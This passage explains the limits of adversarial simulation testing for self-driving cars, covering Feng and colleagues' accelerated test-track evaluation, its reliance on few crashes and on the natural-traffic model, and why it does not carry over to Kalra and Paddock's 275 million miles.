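The much larger speed-ups on the test tracks have no such check, since nobody could drive 25 million ordinary tests there. They also rest on few crashes. To reach that precision, at least about 25 of the 156 tests must have ended in a virtual crash. If the adversary hardly ever produces some type of crash that is dangerous in real traffic, 25 crashes could easily include none of that type, and the estimate would be too low without any sign of a problem.

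The correction also depends on the model of natural traffic. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes caused by cut-ins will be ten times too low. Feng and colleagues varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, and left weather and other conditions to later work. Because the other vehicles were virtual, the trials could not fully test whether the car's sensors would detect real vehicles.

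The speed-up does not carry over to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Feng and colleagues count any crash that causes damage, and they put the rate for human drivers at 1.9 per million miles, about 170 times the death rate. They also record the speed difference at impact, which a tester could use to estimate how many crashes would be fatal. But the method measures only the dangers in the simulator, and a fleet on public roads also meets dangers that nobody thought to include.

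The weights would also have been useful on RARARL's race track. Pan and colleagues reported penalties under interference from an adversary, but nobody can convert those penalties into a crash rate without knowing how likely such interference is in normal driving.
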